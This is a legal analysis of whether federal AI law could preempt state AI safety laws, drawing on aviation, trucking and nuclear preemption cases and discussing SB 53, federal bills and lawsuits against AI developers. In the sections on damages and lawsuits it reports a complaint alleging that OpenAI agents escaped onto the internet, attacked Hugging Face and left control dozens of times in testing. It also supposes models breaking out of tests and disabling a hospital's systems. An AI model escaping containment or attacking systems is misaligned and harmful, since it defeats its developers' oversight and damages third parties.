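The FAA also adopted a general rule against operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly. The Third Circuit reasoned that this rule already covered any unsafe flying that the specific rules missed, so there was no gap for state law to fill. The general rule was important because the statute calls the FAA's standards "minimum standards", which ordinarily suggests that states may add to them.

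The passengers could still recover damages. The Act has a savings clause that preserves other legal remedies, and it requires airlines to carry insurance for injuries, which would make little sense if injured people could not sue. A passenger has to show that the crew fell below the federal standard, and state or territorial law then provides the remedy. The court told the trial judge to reinstate the verdict if the evidence and jury instructions had been consistent with the federal standard.

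In *Elassaad v. Independence Air, Inc.* (2010), a passenger fell while getting off a plane in Philadelphia. The Third Circuit held that the federal field covered operations in the air and did not reach the crew's supervision of passengers leaving a parked plane.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, divides aviation safety by subject. In *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines* (2007), it dismissed claims that airlines should have warned passengers about blood clots on long flights, and it described all of aviation safety as a federal field, a statement as broad as the one in *Abdullah*. It qualified that statement in *Midwest Express Holdings v. Braun* (2009), usually cited as *Martin v. Midwest Express*. A pregnant woman had fallen from an airplane's stairs, which had only one handrail. The airline settled with her for $8 million and tried to recover the money from the manufacturer.

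Under *Martin*, federal law displaces state standards of care only in areas where the FAA has issued "pervasive regulations", according to JD Supra's summary. Federal rules cover warnings to passengers in detail but contain almost nothing about handrails, so the claim over the stairs could proceed under state law. A pilot's fitness to fly, by contrast, is heavily regulated. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Aviation Act displaced California employment claims by a man who said the airline had punished him for reporting that a pilot was unfit.

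In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016), the Third Circuit held that aircraft design is outside the field recognized in *Abdullah*, even though a new design needs federal approval. The FAA must issue a type certificate, which is its finding that the design meets federal safety standards. To obtain one for a wide-body airliner, a manufacturer might submit 300,000 drawings and more than 2,000 reports, and complete 1,600 hours of flight tests.

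David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed just after takeoff in North Carolina. His widow alleged that vibration had loosened screws in the carburetor and let fuel leak into the engine. The trial judge held that the type certificate for the engine's design showed by itself that the manufacturer had met the federal standard of care.

Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, disagreed. The FAA's design rules govern how a company obtains a certificate but set no general standard for making aircraft. Many are narrow technical specifications, such as a requirement that an electric ignition system have at least two igniters. The FAA has a general rule against careless flying but none against careless design. A 1994 statute supported the same conclusion. It barred most suits over small aircraft and their parts after 18 years, which would have been pointless if federal law already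 barred those suits.

The FAA told the court that its standards occupied the field of design safety. The court gave that view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and noted that the agency could not say what the federal standard of care for design was. But it accepted the FAA's narrower point that a state claim might conflict with a particular specification in a type certificate.

Trial courts in the Third Circuit still apply *Abdullah* to negligence claims against airlines and other operators, according to Mondaq's *The Abdullah Rule Remains Alive and Well in Trial Courts*. The circuit therefore uses a federal standard for flying a plane but a state standard for designing one.

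*Sikkelee* protects lawsuits brought after an accident more than it protects state safety statutes. The manufacturer had compared aircraft to oil tankers, whose design and operation the Supreme Court has treated as a federal field. The Third Circuit distinguished the tanker cases because they struck down state regulations that imposed duties before any accident, rather than barring common-law damages claims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also impose duties in advance, so if Congress created a certification program for AI models, a developer could argue that the program preempted these statutes even if injured people could still sue.

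The Second Circuit, which covers New York, also treats air safety as a federal field with limits. In *Goodspeed Airport v. East Haddam* (2011), it held that a small Connecticut airport needed a wetlands permit before cutting down trees that its owner considered a hazard to planes. The permit rule was a generally applicable environmental law and did not regulate flying. In *Jones v. Goodrich Pump & Engine Control Systems* (2023), a case about an Army helicopter crash, the court joined the Third Circuit in holding that claims about aircraft design are outside the federal field.

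### Local rules on drones

Drones have raised the same dispute. Newton, Massachusetts, required owners to register their drones with the city and prohibited flying a drone out of the operator's sight. It also banned flights below 400 feet over private land without the landowner's permission, and flights at any height over city property without the city's permission. Michael Singer, a Newton doctor with an FAA drone certificate, sued the city.

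In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young declined to find that federal law occupied the field of drone regulation, because the FAA had said that states and towns could regulate some aspects of drone use. He still struck down all four challenged provisions of Newton's drone ordinance because they conflicted with federal rules. The altitude ban conflicted most plainly. It prohibited flights below 400 feet without the landowner's permission, while the FAA generally kept small drones below that height, so an operator without permission had almost nowhere in Newton to fly.

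The Fifth Circuit also declined to find field preemption in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024). It upheld Texas's limits on low drone flights over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure because it concluded that federal law leaves room for state rules on such subjects. Texas had protected particular sites, unlike Newton, which had nearly banned an activity that the FAA allowed.

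A state AI law could fail the same way Newton's ordinance did. If a federal agency authorized a company to release a model nationwide and a state also required its own permission, a court could find a conflict without deciding whether Congress had occupied the field. A state law requiring the company to publish a summary of its tests would be easier to defend, because the company could comply and still release the model.

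### Airline prices, routes and services

Congress wrote an express preemption clause for the economic side of aviation. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of fares and routes and, to stop states from imposing their own controls, barred state laws "relating to" an airline's rates, routes or services. The current wording is "related to a price, route, or service".

The Supreme Court read the clause broadly in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). State attorneys general had issued guidelines against deceptive fare advertising. The guidelines set no fares, but the Court held that they were sufficiently connected to fares because advertising rules affect how airlines price and sell seats.

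*American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) set a limit on federal preemption of state-law claims against airlines. The airline had reduced the value of frequent-flyer miles that customers had already earned. They could not sue under Illinois's consumer fraud law, but they could sue for breach of contract, because a court would then be enforcing the airline's own promise. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the airline had expelled a rabbi from its frequent-flyer program for complaining too often. He relied on a Minnesota rule that parties must perform contracts in good faith, and lost because the state imposed that duty regardless of what the parties had agreed.

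The same distinction could matter if Congress used this language for AI services. A hospital could probably still enforce a developer's contractual promise to test a model before each update. A state law requiring every developer to follow its published safety framework would be harder to defend against preemption, because the state would be imposing the duty even though the company wrote the framework.

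New York's passenger-rights law shows that a health purpose does little to save a state law under this clause. After a storm trapped passengers on planes at Kennedy Airport for hours in 2007, the state required airlines to provide food, water, fresh air and working toilets when a delay on the ground exceeded three hours. In *Air Transport Association v. Cuomo* (2008), the Second Circuit held that these were airline services no matter how badly passengers needed them, so the clause preempted the state law. The federal Department of Transportation issued its own rules on such delays the following year.

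The clause still did not displace most state aviation law. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) lists airport zoning, the powers of airport security staff and state licensing of pilots among the subjects the clause did not affect. But a state law that survives the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 may still be invalid under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. In *Ventress*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that the 1978 Act did not displace the employee's claims, then held in 2014 that the 1958 Act did. The First Circuit has also held that pilot qualifications are a federal matter, so state licensing of pilots is more open to challenge than the other examples.

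### Trucking, where Congress saved state safety authority

In the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994, Congress applied nearly the same economic clause to trucking. States may not enforce laws related to the price, route or service of a company that carries goods by truck. But Congress added an exception for "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles". A state can therefore require trucks to have working brakes, even though it cannot cap what a trucker charges for a delivery.

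In *Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a state can pass this safety authority on to its cities, which may use it to regulate tow trucks. A rule qualifies only if it genuinely responds to safety concerns. A safety purpose protects a state trucking rule, even though under *Pacific Gas* the same purpose invalidates a state moratorium on reactors. But in *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Association* (2008), the Court refused to create a broader exception for public health and struck down Maine's rules requiring delivery companies to check that packages of tobacco were not going to minors.

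In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the safety exception to a freight broker that owned no trucks. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his stopped tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued C.H. Robinson, the broker that had arranged the truck's shipment, for negligently hiring a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. The lower courts held that the 1994 Act preempted his claim.

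On May 14, 2026, the justices unanimously reversed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a state's safety authority includes its negligence law, and that a duty to choose a trucking company carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. The broker and the federal government had argued that this reading of the exception would leave the preemption clause with no effect. Barrett replied that many state laws on trucking prices and routes have nothing to do with safety and would remain preempted.

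Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the case was closer. He agreed with the result mainly because Congress had sought "economic deregulation—not safety deregulation". Federal law did little to make brokers choose safe carriers, so preemption would have left brokers with no meaningful safety rules. He doubted that Congress had done that through indirect language in an economic statute. A developer would face the same objection if it relied on an unclear clause in a law promoting AI innovation to avoid state safety duties.

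Under a separate statute, the Department of Transportation can still set aside a state truck safety rule stricter than its own if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit held that the 1994 Act did not preempt California's meal and rest breaks for truck drivers. The department used its power under the separate statute to override the same rules in 2018, and the court upheld that decision in 2021. The statute expressly gave the department this power, while the FCC and FTC had no such provision to cite in their proposals on state AI laws.

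| | Safety | Prices and other economic matters | Source of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Federal for radiation, with some powers shared by agreement | States decide whether a plant is needed and what customers pay | Atomic Energy Act, as read in *Pacific Gas* |
| Aviation | Federal for flight operations; state law largely governs suits over design | States may not regulate airline prices, routes or services | Courts inferred the safety field; Congress wrote the economic clause |
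| Trucking | Shared, with a federal power to override some state rules | States may not regulate the prices, routes or services of freight carriers | An express clause and an express safety exception |

### Would a court infer a field of AI model safety?

The amount of danger does not explain these differences. Truck accidents killed about 5,000 people in the United States in 2022, a figure Kavanaugh cited in *Montgomery*, and airline crashes kill far fewer in almost any year. Yet Congress left states a large role in truck safety. The state frontier laws deal with possible disasters much worse than a truck accident, but that alone would not make their subject federal. A judge would look for a federal statute and examine what Congress did in it.

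No such statute exists for frontier models. A developer can ordinarily release one in the United States without federal permission, which an airliner needs to take off.

The case would be harder if Congress created one agency for frontier models, told it to set "minimum standards" for their safety, and did not mention state law. Even hundreds of pages of federal rules on testing for biological and cyber capabilities might not occupy the field. In *Sikkelee*, a long and technical approval process did not displace state standards in damages suits. A state would also point to the word "minimum", which normally suggests that others may require more.

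The developer's argument would be stronger if the agency also adopted a general rule against developing or operating a frontier model recklessly, licensed the people in charge of training, and supervised each model after release. The scheme would then be more like the aviation regulation in *Abdullah*, with specific rules backed by a general duty. A state could no longer argue that its law addressed dangers the federal rules did not cover.

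In California, *Martin* might lead a court to examine the state's law one duty at a time. If the agency regulated the security of model weights in detail but issued no rules on incident reporting, SB 53's weight security requirements could be preempted while its incident reporting requirements remained in force. The outcome would depend on how broadly the court defined the subject being regulated. The developer would argue that the subject was "frontier model safety", while California would argue that the court should ask whether federal rules covered each particular duty.

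A single regulator would help the developer's case but not settle it. The FAA oversees both flying and aircraft design, yet the Third Circuit found a federal standard of care for flying and not for aircraft design. Congress also gave one agency authority over car safety standards, but the Supreme Court has looked for specific conflicts between those standards and state law rather than treating car safety as a federal field.

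The agency's own opinion might not settle the preemption question either. The federal government argued against preemption in *Burbank*, for federal preemption of the aircraft design field in *Sikkelee*, and for the broker in *Montgomery*, and the courts rejected its position each time. An AI agency that announced it had occupied the field would still have to show that Congress wanted that result.

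Congress has good policy reasons to make model development mainly a federal subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, argue that developers sell similar models across a national market and that federal agencies can more easily recruit the experts needed to assess extreme risks. They also warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say has happened with nuclear power and medicines. A judge could use the arguments for uniformity to interpret a federal safety statute, but those arguments cannot take the place of a statute.

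Even a broad field would probably have limits. Bullock notes that courts rarely, if ever, define a field so widely that it covers every state law on an important technology. A federal field of model safety might include the tests a developer runs before release and the security of its weights. It would be much harder to extend the field to a state rule requiring a doctor to check an AI system's diagnosis before treating a patient. The Third Circuit similarly declined to extend the field of flight safety to a fall from a parked plane.

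## Do damages suits and whistleblower claims survive federal safety rules?

When federal law bars a state from writing safety rules, the state can often still hold a company liable for the harm it causes. The threat of damages also changes how the company behaves, so the distinction can look artificial. Courts draw it because Congress often gives an agency power over safety standards without giving injured people a federal right to compensation, and they hesitate to conclude that Congress meant to leave those people without any.

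### Plutonium in Karen Silkwood's apartment

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a federally licensed Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel for reactors. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), monitors detected plutonium on her three days in a row in November 1974. On the third day, a company team found contamination in her bathroom, kitchen and bedroom, and she lost many of her belongings. She died six days later in a car accident that the Court described as unrelated.

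Silkwood's father sued under Oklahoma tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injuries. Kerr-McGee admitted that the plutonium came from its plant but claimed that Silkwood had removed it to embarrass the company. The jury rejected that claim, although nobody established how the contamination had happened. Federal investigators had found only one violation related to the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. The jury still awarded $505,000 for personal injury and property damage, and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others.

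The Tenth Circuit threw out $500,000 of the first award because Oklahoma's workers' compensation system covered the personal injury. It also threw out the punitive award as preempted, and only that ruling reached the Supreme Court.

Justice Byron White wrote in *Pacific Gas* that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety. Less than a year later, he wrote for a 5–4 majority that the field did not include damages. Congress had never created a federal remedy for radiation injuries, and White found it hard to believe that Congress would abolish the state remedies without comment.

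Justice White's best evidence that federal law allowed state damages suits was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Nuclear companies had told Congress that a single accident could bankrupt them in state court. Congress responded by letting regulators require up to $60 million of private insurance, promising up to $500 million more from the government, and capping liability for one accident at $560 million. The companies would not have needed this help if federal law already barred the suits. The Act did not cover Kerr-McGee's plant at the time, but the congressional committees that reported on it assumed that state law determined injured people's rights.

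White conceded that liability regulates a plant in practice. He wrote that Congress had chosen to "tolerate whatever tension there was" between exclusive federal standards and state damages. Punitive damages had long been part of state tort law, so Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to exclude them, which it failed to do. Federal law would still preempt a state award that conflicted irreconcilably with a federal standard or frustrated a federal objective.

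The four dissenters accepted that Oklahoma could require compensation for Silkwood's estate but objected to punitive damages. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that a company that owes compensation can keep following the federal rules and pay for any harm that results, whereas punitive damages are meant to make it change its conduct. A company that met only the federal standard would face larger and larger awards until it adopted the jury's standard. The $10 million punitive award was also 100 times the highest fine regulators could impose for a single violation when the Court ruled.

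Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the trial judge had told jurors they could disregard federal regulations that "defy human credence". He thought the Court had given the agency's job to people who knew nothing about nuclear technology.

The dissenters were right about the effect of punitive damages, and White hardly denied it. But preemption depends on what Congress intended, and most of the evidence of that intent supported White's position. The Tenth Circuit later ordered a new trial on punitive damages, and Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

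### How Congress changed nuclear liability in 1988

Congress then moved toward the dissenters' position. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 bars punitive damages over a nuclear incident if the federal government must pay on the defendant's behalf under an indemnity agreement. Blackmun had warned that taxpayers could end up paying damages meant to punish a company.

The 1988 Act also turned suits over nuclear incidents into federal claims, which defendants can move to federal court. Judges must still apply the law of the state where the incident happened, unless it is inconsistent with the federal liability provisions. In litigation over the Three Mile Island accident, the Third Circuit held in *In re TMI* (1995) that federal limits on radiation releases set the operator's duty of care. Residents had to prove that the plant had exceeded those limits, much as passengers suing an airline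 under *Abdullah* must prove a breach of a federal standard before they can use a state remedy.

The Tenth Circuit ruled more favorably for plaintiffs in *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015), which concerned plutonium from a nuclear weapons plant near Denver. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that neighboring landowners could pursue an ordinary state nuisance claim even if they failed to prove a "nuclear incident" as the Act defines it.

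A right to sue is worth much less if a federal rule defines what counts as careless. Suppose an AI model breaks out of a test and disables a hospital's computers. Under the approach in *TMI*, the hospital would have to show that the developer broke a federal testing rule. If the developer had followed the rule, the hospital would lose, even if the rule was outdated and any careful company would have done more.

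### A nuclear whistleblower, and SB 53

Vera English was a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina. She complained to managers and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When the company did not act, she left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. The spots were still there days later, when she showed them to her supervisor. General Electric took her off laboratory work and eventually dismissed her.

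A federal statute let nuclear workers complain to the Labor Department about retaliation, but the department rejected English's complaint because she had missed the 30-day deadline. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously let her suit proceed. Blackmun, writing for the Court, acknowledged that such suits might influence how managers deal with safety complaints. But a state law with no safety purpose falls within the preempted nuclear field only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on operators' decisions about radiological safety, and he thought this effect was much weaker than that of the damages in *Silkwood*. General Electric also argued that the federal complaint procedure was meant to be the only remedy. Blackmun found no sign that Congress meant to take away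 state claims, even though the federal procedure had a short deadline and excluded workers who deliberately caused a violation.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions go further than the tort claim English brought. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting, or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting, a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or can investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal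 reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

If Congress created a federal field of AI model safety, the ban on retaliation would have a good chance of surviving under *English*, because firing an employee is not a decision about how safe a model should be. But California wrote these provisions to expose catastrophic risks, whereas the North Carolina emotional distress tort in *English* had nothing to do with nuclear safety. Under *Pacific Gas*, a state law with a safety purpose is preempted in an occupied field. The internal channel is even more vulnerable, since it regulates how a company runs part of its safety program.

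An employee who lost SB 53's protection could still use California's general whistleblower statute, which covers every industry. New York employees already rely on a statute of that kind. It protects them less than SB 53 now protects employees in California, but it might be more likely to survive federal safety rules.

### The suits against AI developers

No federal agency regulates the safety of frontier models, so people who sue developers today do not need *Silkwood* to keep their claims from being preempted. They sue under generally applicable law, and the early disputes are mostly about what that law covers.

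In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered that twelve product liability cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which could defeat the claims because product liability law traditionally covers only products. It made a similar argument in federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a case against Character AI, a court treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design.

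Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, could give developers a preemption defense. The National Law Review describes that defense as unlikely to succeed because the plaintiffs are challenging the developer's own design choices.

Florida also wants a court to control model development. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed on June 1 in Highlands County accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares), and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

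Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its suit against OpenAI. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. A preemption defense does not ordinarily entitle a defendant to a federal court, and Congress has passed no AI equivalent of the 1988 provision that lets defendants move nuclear accident suits there, so state judges may be the first to hear the defense in such cases.

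Later that month Florida asked the state judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Eight other states sued the company in October and want a court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

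On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a broad California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They object to five practices, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

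California nonprofits are seeking a court order that would bar developing or deploying more capable AI systems and letting AI systems direct research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled as of November 13.

State law may block a suit under the Unfair Competition Law before a court reaches preemption. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice. They can win an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported doubts among lawyers about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

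California's attorney general does not face the same requirement, and sued OpenAI in the same court three days later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns harm that has already happened. It alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

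The attorney general sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. SB 53 would be an awkward fit for these facts, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident under that law only if it causes death or injury. General laws like the two in this suit can cover conduct that the legislature did not foresee when it wrote a specific law like SB 53.

### Is an order to stop training a remedy or a safety rule?

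If Congress passed an AI safety statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, it would displace state safety rules. A judge would then have to decide whether an injunction against training is displaced too, or is allowed like the damages in *Silkwood*.

Developers opposing an injunction would begin with Justice Blackmun's dissent in *Silkwood*. He assumed that even the majority would not let a state court shut down a nuclear plant as a nuisance because it was unsafe, and Justice White's majority opinion did not contradict him. A company can pay damages and keep operating, but an injunction would force it to stop or be punished for contempt, replacing the agency's view of acceptable risk with the judge's.

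The Supreme Court expressed a similar concern in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), when several states asked the courts to cap power plants' carbon emissions. It said an expert agency was better equipped than judges to set such limits. The suit relied on federal common law, so the Court did not decide whether federal law preempted state nuisance law.

Plaintiffs would reply that injunctions are as traditional in nuisance law as punitive damages are in tort law, so the developer must show that Congress meant to exclude injunctions. Their best precedent is *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), in which Vermont landowners sought damages and an injunction against a paper mill across Lake Champlain in New York. The Court held that federal water pollution law let them sue under New York's nuisance law but not Vermont's, and it refused to treat damages and injunctions differently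 when Congress had not. Plaintiffs could add that a court grants an injunction after proof against a particular company, while a safety statute also binds companies that have done nothing wrong.

Whether a court would see the order as a remedy or a safety rule probably depends on its breadth. Suppose a judge found that OpenAI's agents had repeatedly escaped from a test environment and ordered the company to stop using that environment until engineers had closed the gaps. That order would look like a remedy because it would end conduct that had already harmed someone. The nonprofits' proposed order would cover five developers and systems that do not yet exist. A court would very likely treat it as a safety rule, because it would work much like California's moratorium on new reactors but without the economic purpose that saved the moratorium in *Pacific Gas*.

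Damages suits would be more likely to survive, but they might not. White relied heavily on the history of Price-Anderson, and an AI statute might have no such history. A court could also find that a verdict upset a balance the agency had struck, as the Third Circuit did when it barred suits over phones that met the federal radiation limit. A liability cap would help plaintiffs argue that their suits survive, because Congress has no reason to cap suits it has abolished. Developers may have reason to ask for a cap. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

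Congress can also undo an injunction more easily than an award of damages. In 1852 the Supreme Court held that a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed navigation, and ordered its owners to raise or remove it. Congress then declared the bridge lawful. In *Pennsylvania v. Wheeling and Belmont Bridge* (1855), the Court refused to enforce its earlier order, but said that Congress could not have taken away a judgment for damages. If a California judge halted a training run and Congress later licensed it, the developer could ask the judge to lift the order, but would still owe any damages already awarded in a final judgment.

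## How courts would read the preemption clauses in federal bills

Congress could settle most disputes over state AI laws by enacting an express preemption clause. Members have drafted several since 2025, but none has become law. The clauses differ enough in wording that one could preempt a state law that another would leave in force.

### The 2025 moratorium and *Murphy v. NCAA*

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models and systems. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace those laws. Senate procedure for budget bills excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Bullock recounts that later changes exempted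 generally applicable laws and cut the period to five years. The Senate still voted 99–1 in July to remove the provision.

Under a funding condition, unlike preemption, a state can keep its laws by refusing the money. The House version was a direct ban, which raised a constitutional question the Supreme Court had considered in *Murphy*.

A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for states to authorize sports betting. New Jersey repealed its ban on betting at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. The leagues defended the federal provision as ordinary preemption. Justice Samuel Alito answered that preemption requires a federal provision to regulate private parties, and this one did not. It only restricted what laws state legislatures could have. It gave nobody a federal right to take bets and imposed no federal duty on anyone who did.

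Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* to mean that Congress cannot bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme to regulate the private actors in it. Justice Alito's opinion seems to require less. He discussed the Airline Deregulation Act, whose preemption clause is also phrased as an order to the states, and said the phrasing did not matter because the clause gives airlines a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. Congress can therefore displace state law to leave an activity largely unregulated. It did so again in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars state taxes on internet access.

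A moratorium would probably satisfy *Murphy* if its text gave developers a right to build and sell models free of state AI rules. A state would reply that airlines still had extensive federal rules in 1978, while the moratorium left AI developers with almost none. No court has ruled on a ban that broad with so few federal rules in place. The state's argument would be much weaker against the later bills, because they impose federal duties on developers.

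### "Specifically regulating" model development

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Large developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and hire federally licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. In exchange, the states would lose their authority over model development for three years.

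The preemption clause covers any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the most detailed analysis of those words. "Development" means what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. The draft exempts generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

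No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would compare it with phrases they know. "Relating to" is one of the broadest, and under the airline statute it preempted guidelines on fare advertising. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on unwanted commercial email, uses the much narrower phrase "expressly regulates", which covers a state law only if the law's own words regulate such email.

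A state law might let hospitals buy an AI system only if its developer tested the model for medical errors before release. A clause preempting state laws "relating to" model development would cover it, because the law is connected with development. A clause preempting any law that "expressly regulates" development might not, because the law places a duty only on hospitals. A clause that uses "specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two, and a judge would have to decide whether a rule for hospitals that influences developers counts as a regulation of development.

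Bullock thinks courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice. On that reading, the clause would displace far more than the state frontier laws. Bullock lists, among others, California's AB 2013 on training data, the law that replaced Colorado's AI act, and parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Texas could still prosecute people under its general laws against such material.

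Other commentators read the clause as covering only the three frontier laws and future laws like them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also names those three among the laws the draft could preempt. But the narrowest reading is hard to reconcile with a sponsor's account. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would preempt AB 2013, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and part of SB 942, a California law that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. A watermark appears in what a model produces after release, so if a duty to add one regulates development, the clause reaches well beyond rules about training.

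A good textual argument still supports a narrower reading than Bullock's. If "specifically regulating" covers every law that has the effect of regulating development, the word "specifically" adds very little, and judges try to give each word of a statute a purpose. The section-by-section summary describes the clause as covering laws "specifically targeting" development, which also suggests that it covers only laws aimed at developers, though a judge would give the summary much less weight than the text.

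The text might even leave in force parts of the frontier laws that the sponsors meant to replace. "Development" ends at deployment, so California could argue that SB 53's duty to report an incident involving a released model regulates what happens after development. The law's duty to publish a framework for assessing models before release would almost certainly be preempted.

### Looking past the label: *National Meat*

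Bullock's best authority for a practical test is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging and shocking cows that could not stand. In response, California banned slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk or selling their meat. Federal rules were more permissive for pigs, often allowing a slaughterhouse to process one that could not walk after an inspector had examined it.

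The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to or departing from federal requirements for a slaughterhouse's premises, facilities and operations. California argued that this clause did not cover its sales ban because the ban applied only after slaughter. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" about how to operate. If the clause did not cover such bans, she reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way.

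In the ruling, Kagan said the clause would not usually prevent states from regulating a slaughterhouse's commercial sales. California's sales ban failed because it enforced the same operating rule as the rest of the statute. She also distinguished California's law from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which keep horses out of the slaughterhouse altogether rather than regulating how it handles animals once they arrive.

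The Ninth Circuit has applied similar reasoning to energy. In *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023), it held that a federal law on appliance efficiency preempted Berkeley's ban on gas pipes in new buildings, because a gas stove is useless without a pipe. A trial judge in Manhattan declined to follow that ruling in 2025. The federal clause in the Berkeley case covers state rules "concerning" an appliance's energy use, which is broader than "specifically regulating", so neither that case nor *National Meat* would settle what the June draft means.

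### A chatbot rule that only retraining can satisfy

Many state chatbot laws regulate the company that offers the service. Bullock cites Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act as an example of a law that the June draft might or might not preempt, because a company may have to change how it trains or fine-tunes the model to comply.

Suppose a state bars companies from offering a chatbot that encourages self-harm in more than one of every 10,000 conversations about suicide. One company's chatbot does so in 50 of every 10,000. Better instructions to the model and a filter on its answers reduce that to five, but only retraining reduces it to one. The company must therefore retrain the model or stop offering the chatbot in the state, even though the law does not mention training.

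The company would cite *National Meat* and argue that the rule is a command to developers, even though it is written as a rule about services. The state's best answer is the exemption for post-deployment activities, which Trahan's office describes as covering the "offering" of AI products. The meat inspection statute had no comparable exemption for sales. If the exemption protects only rules that a company can satisfy without changing the model, it is much narrower than its wording suggests.

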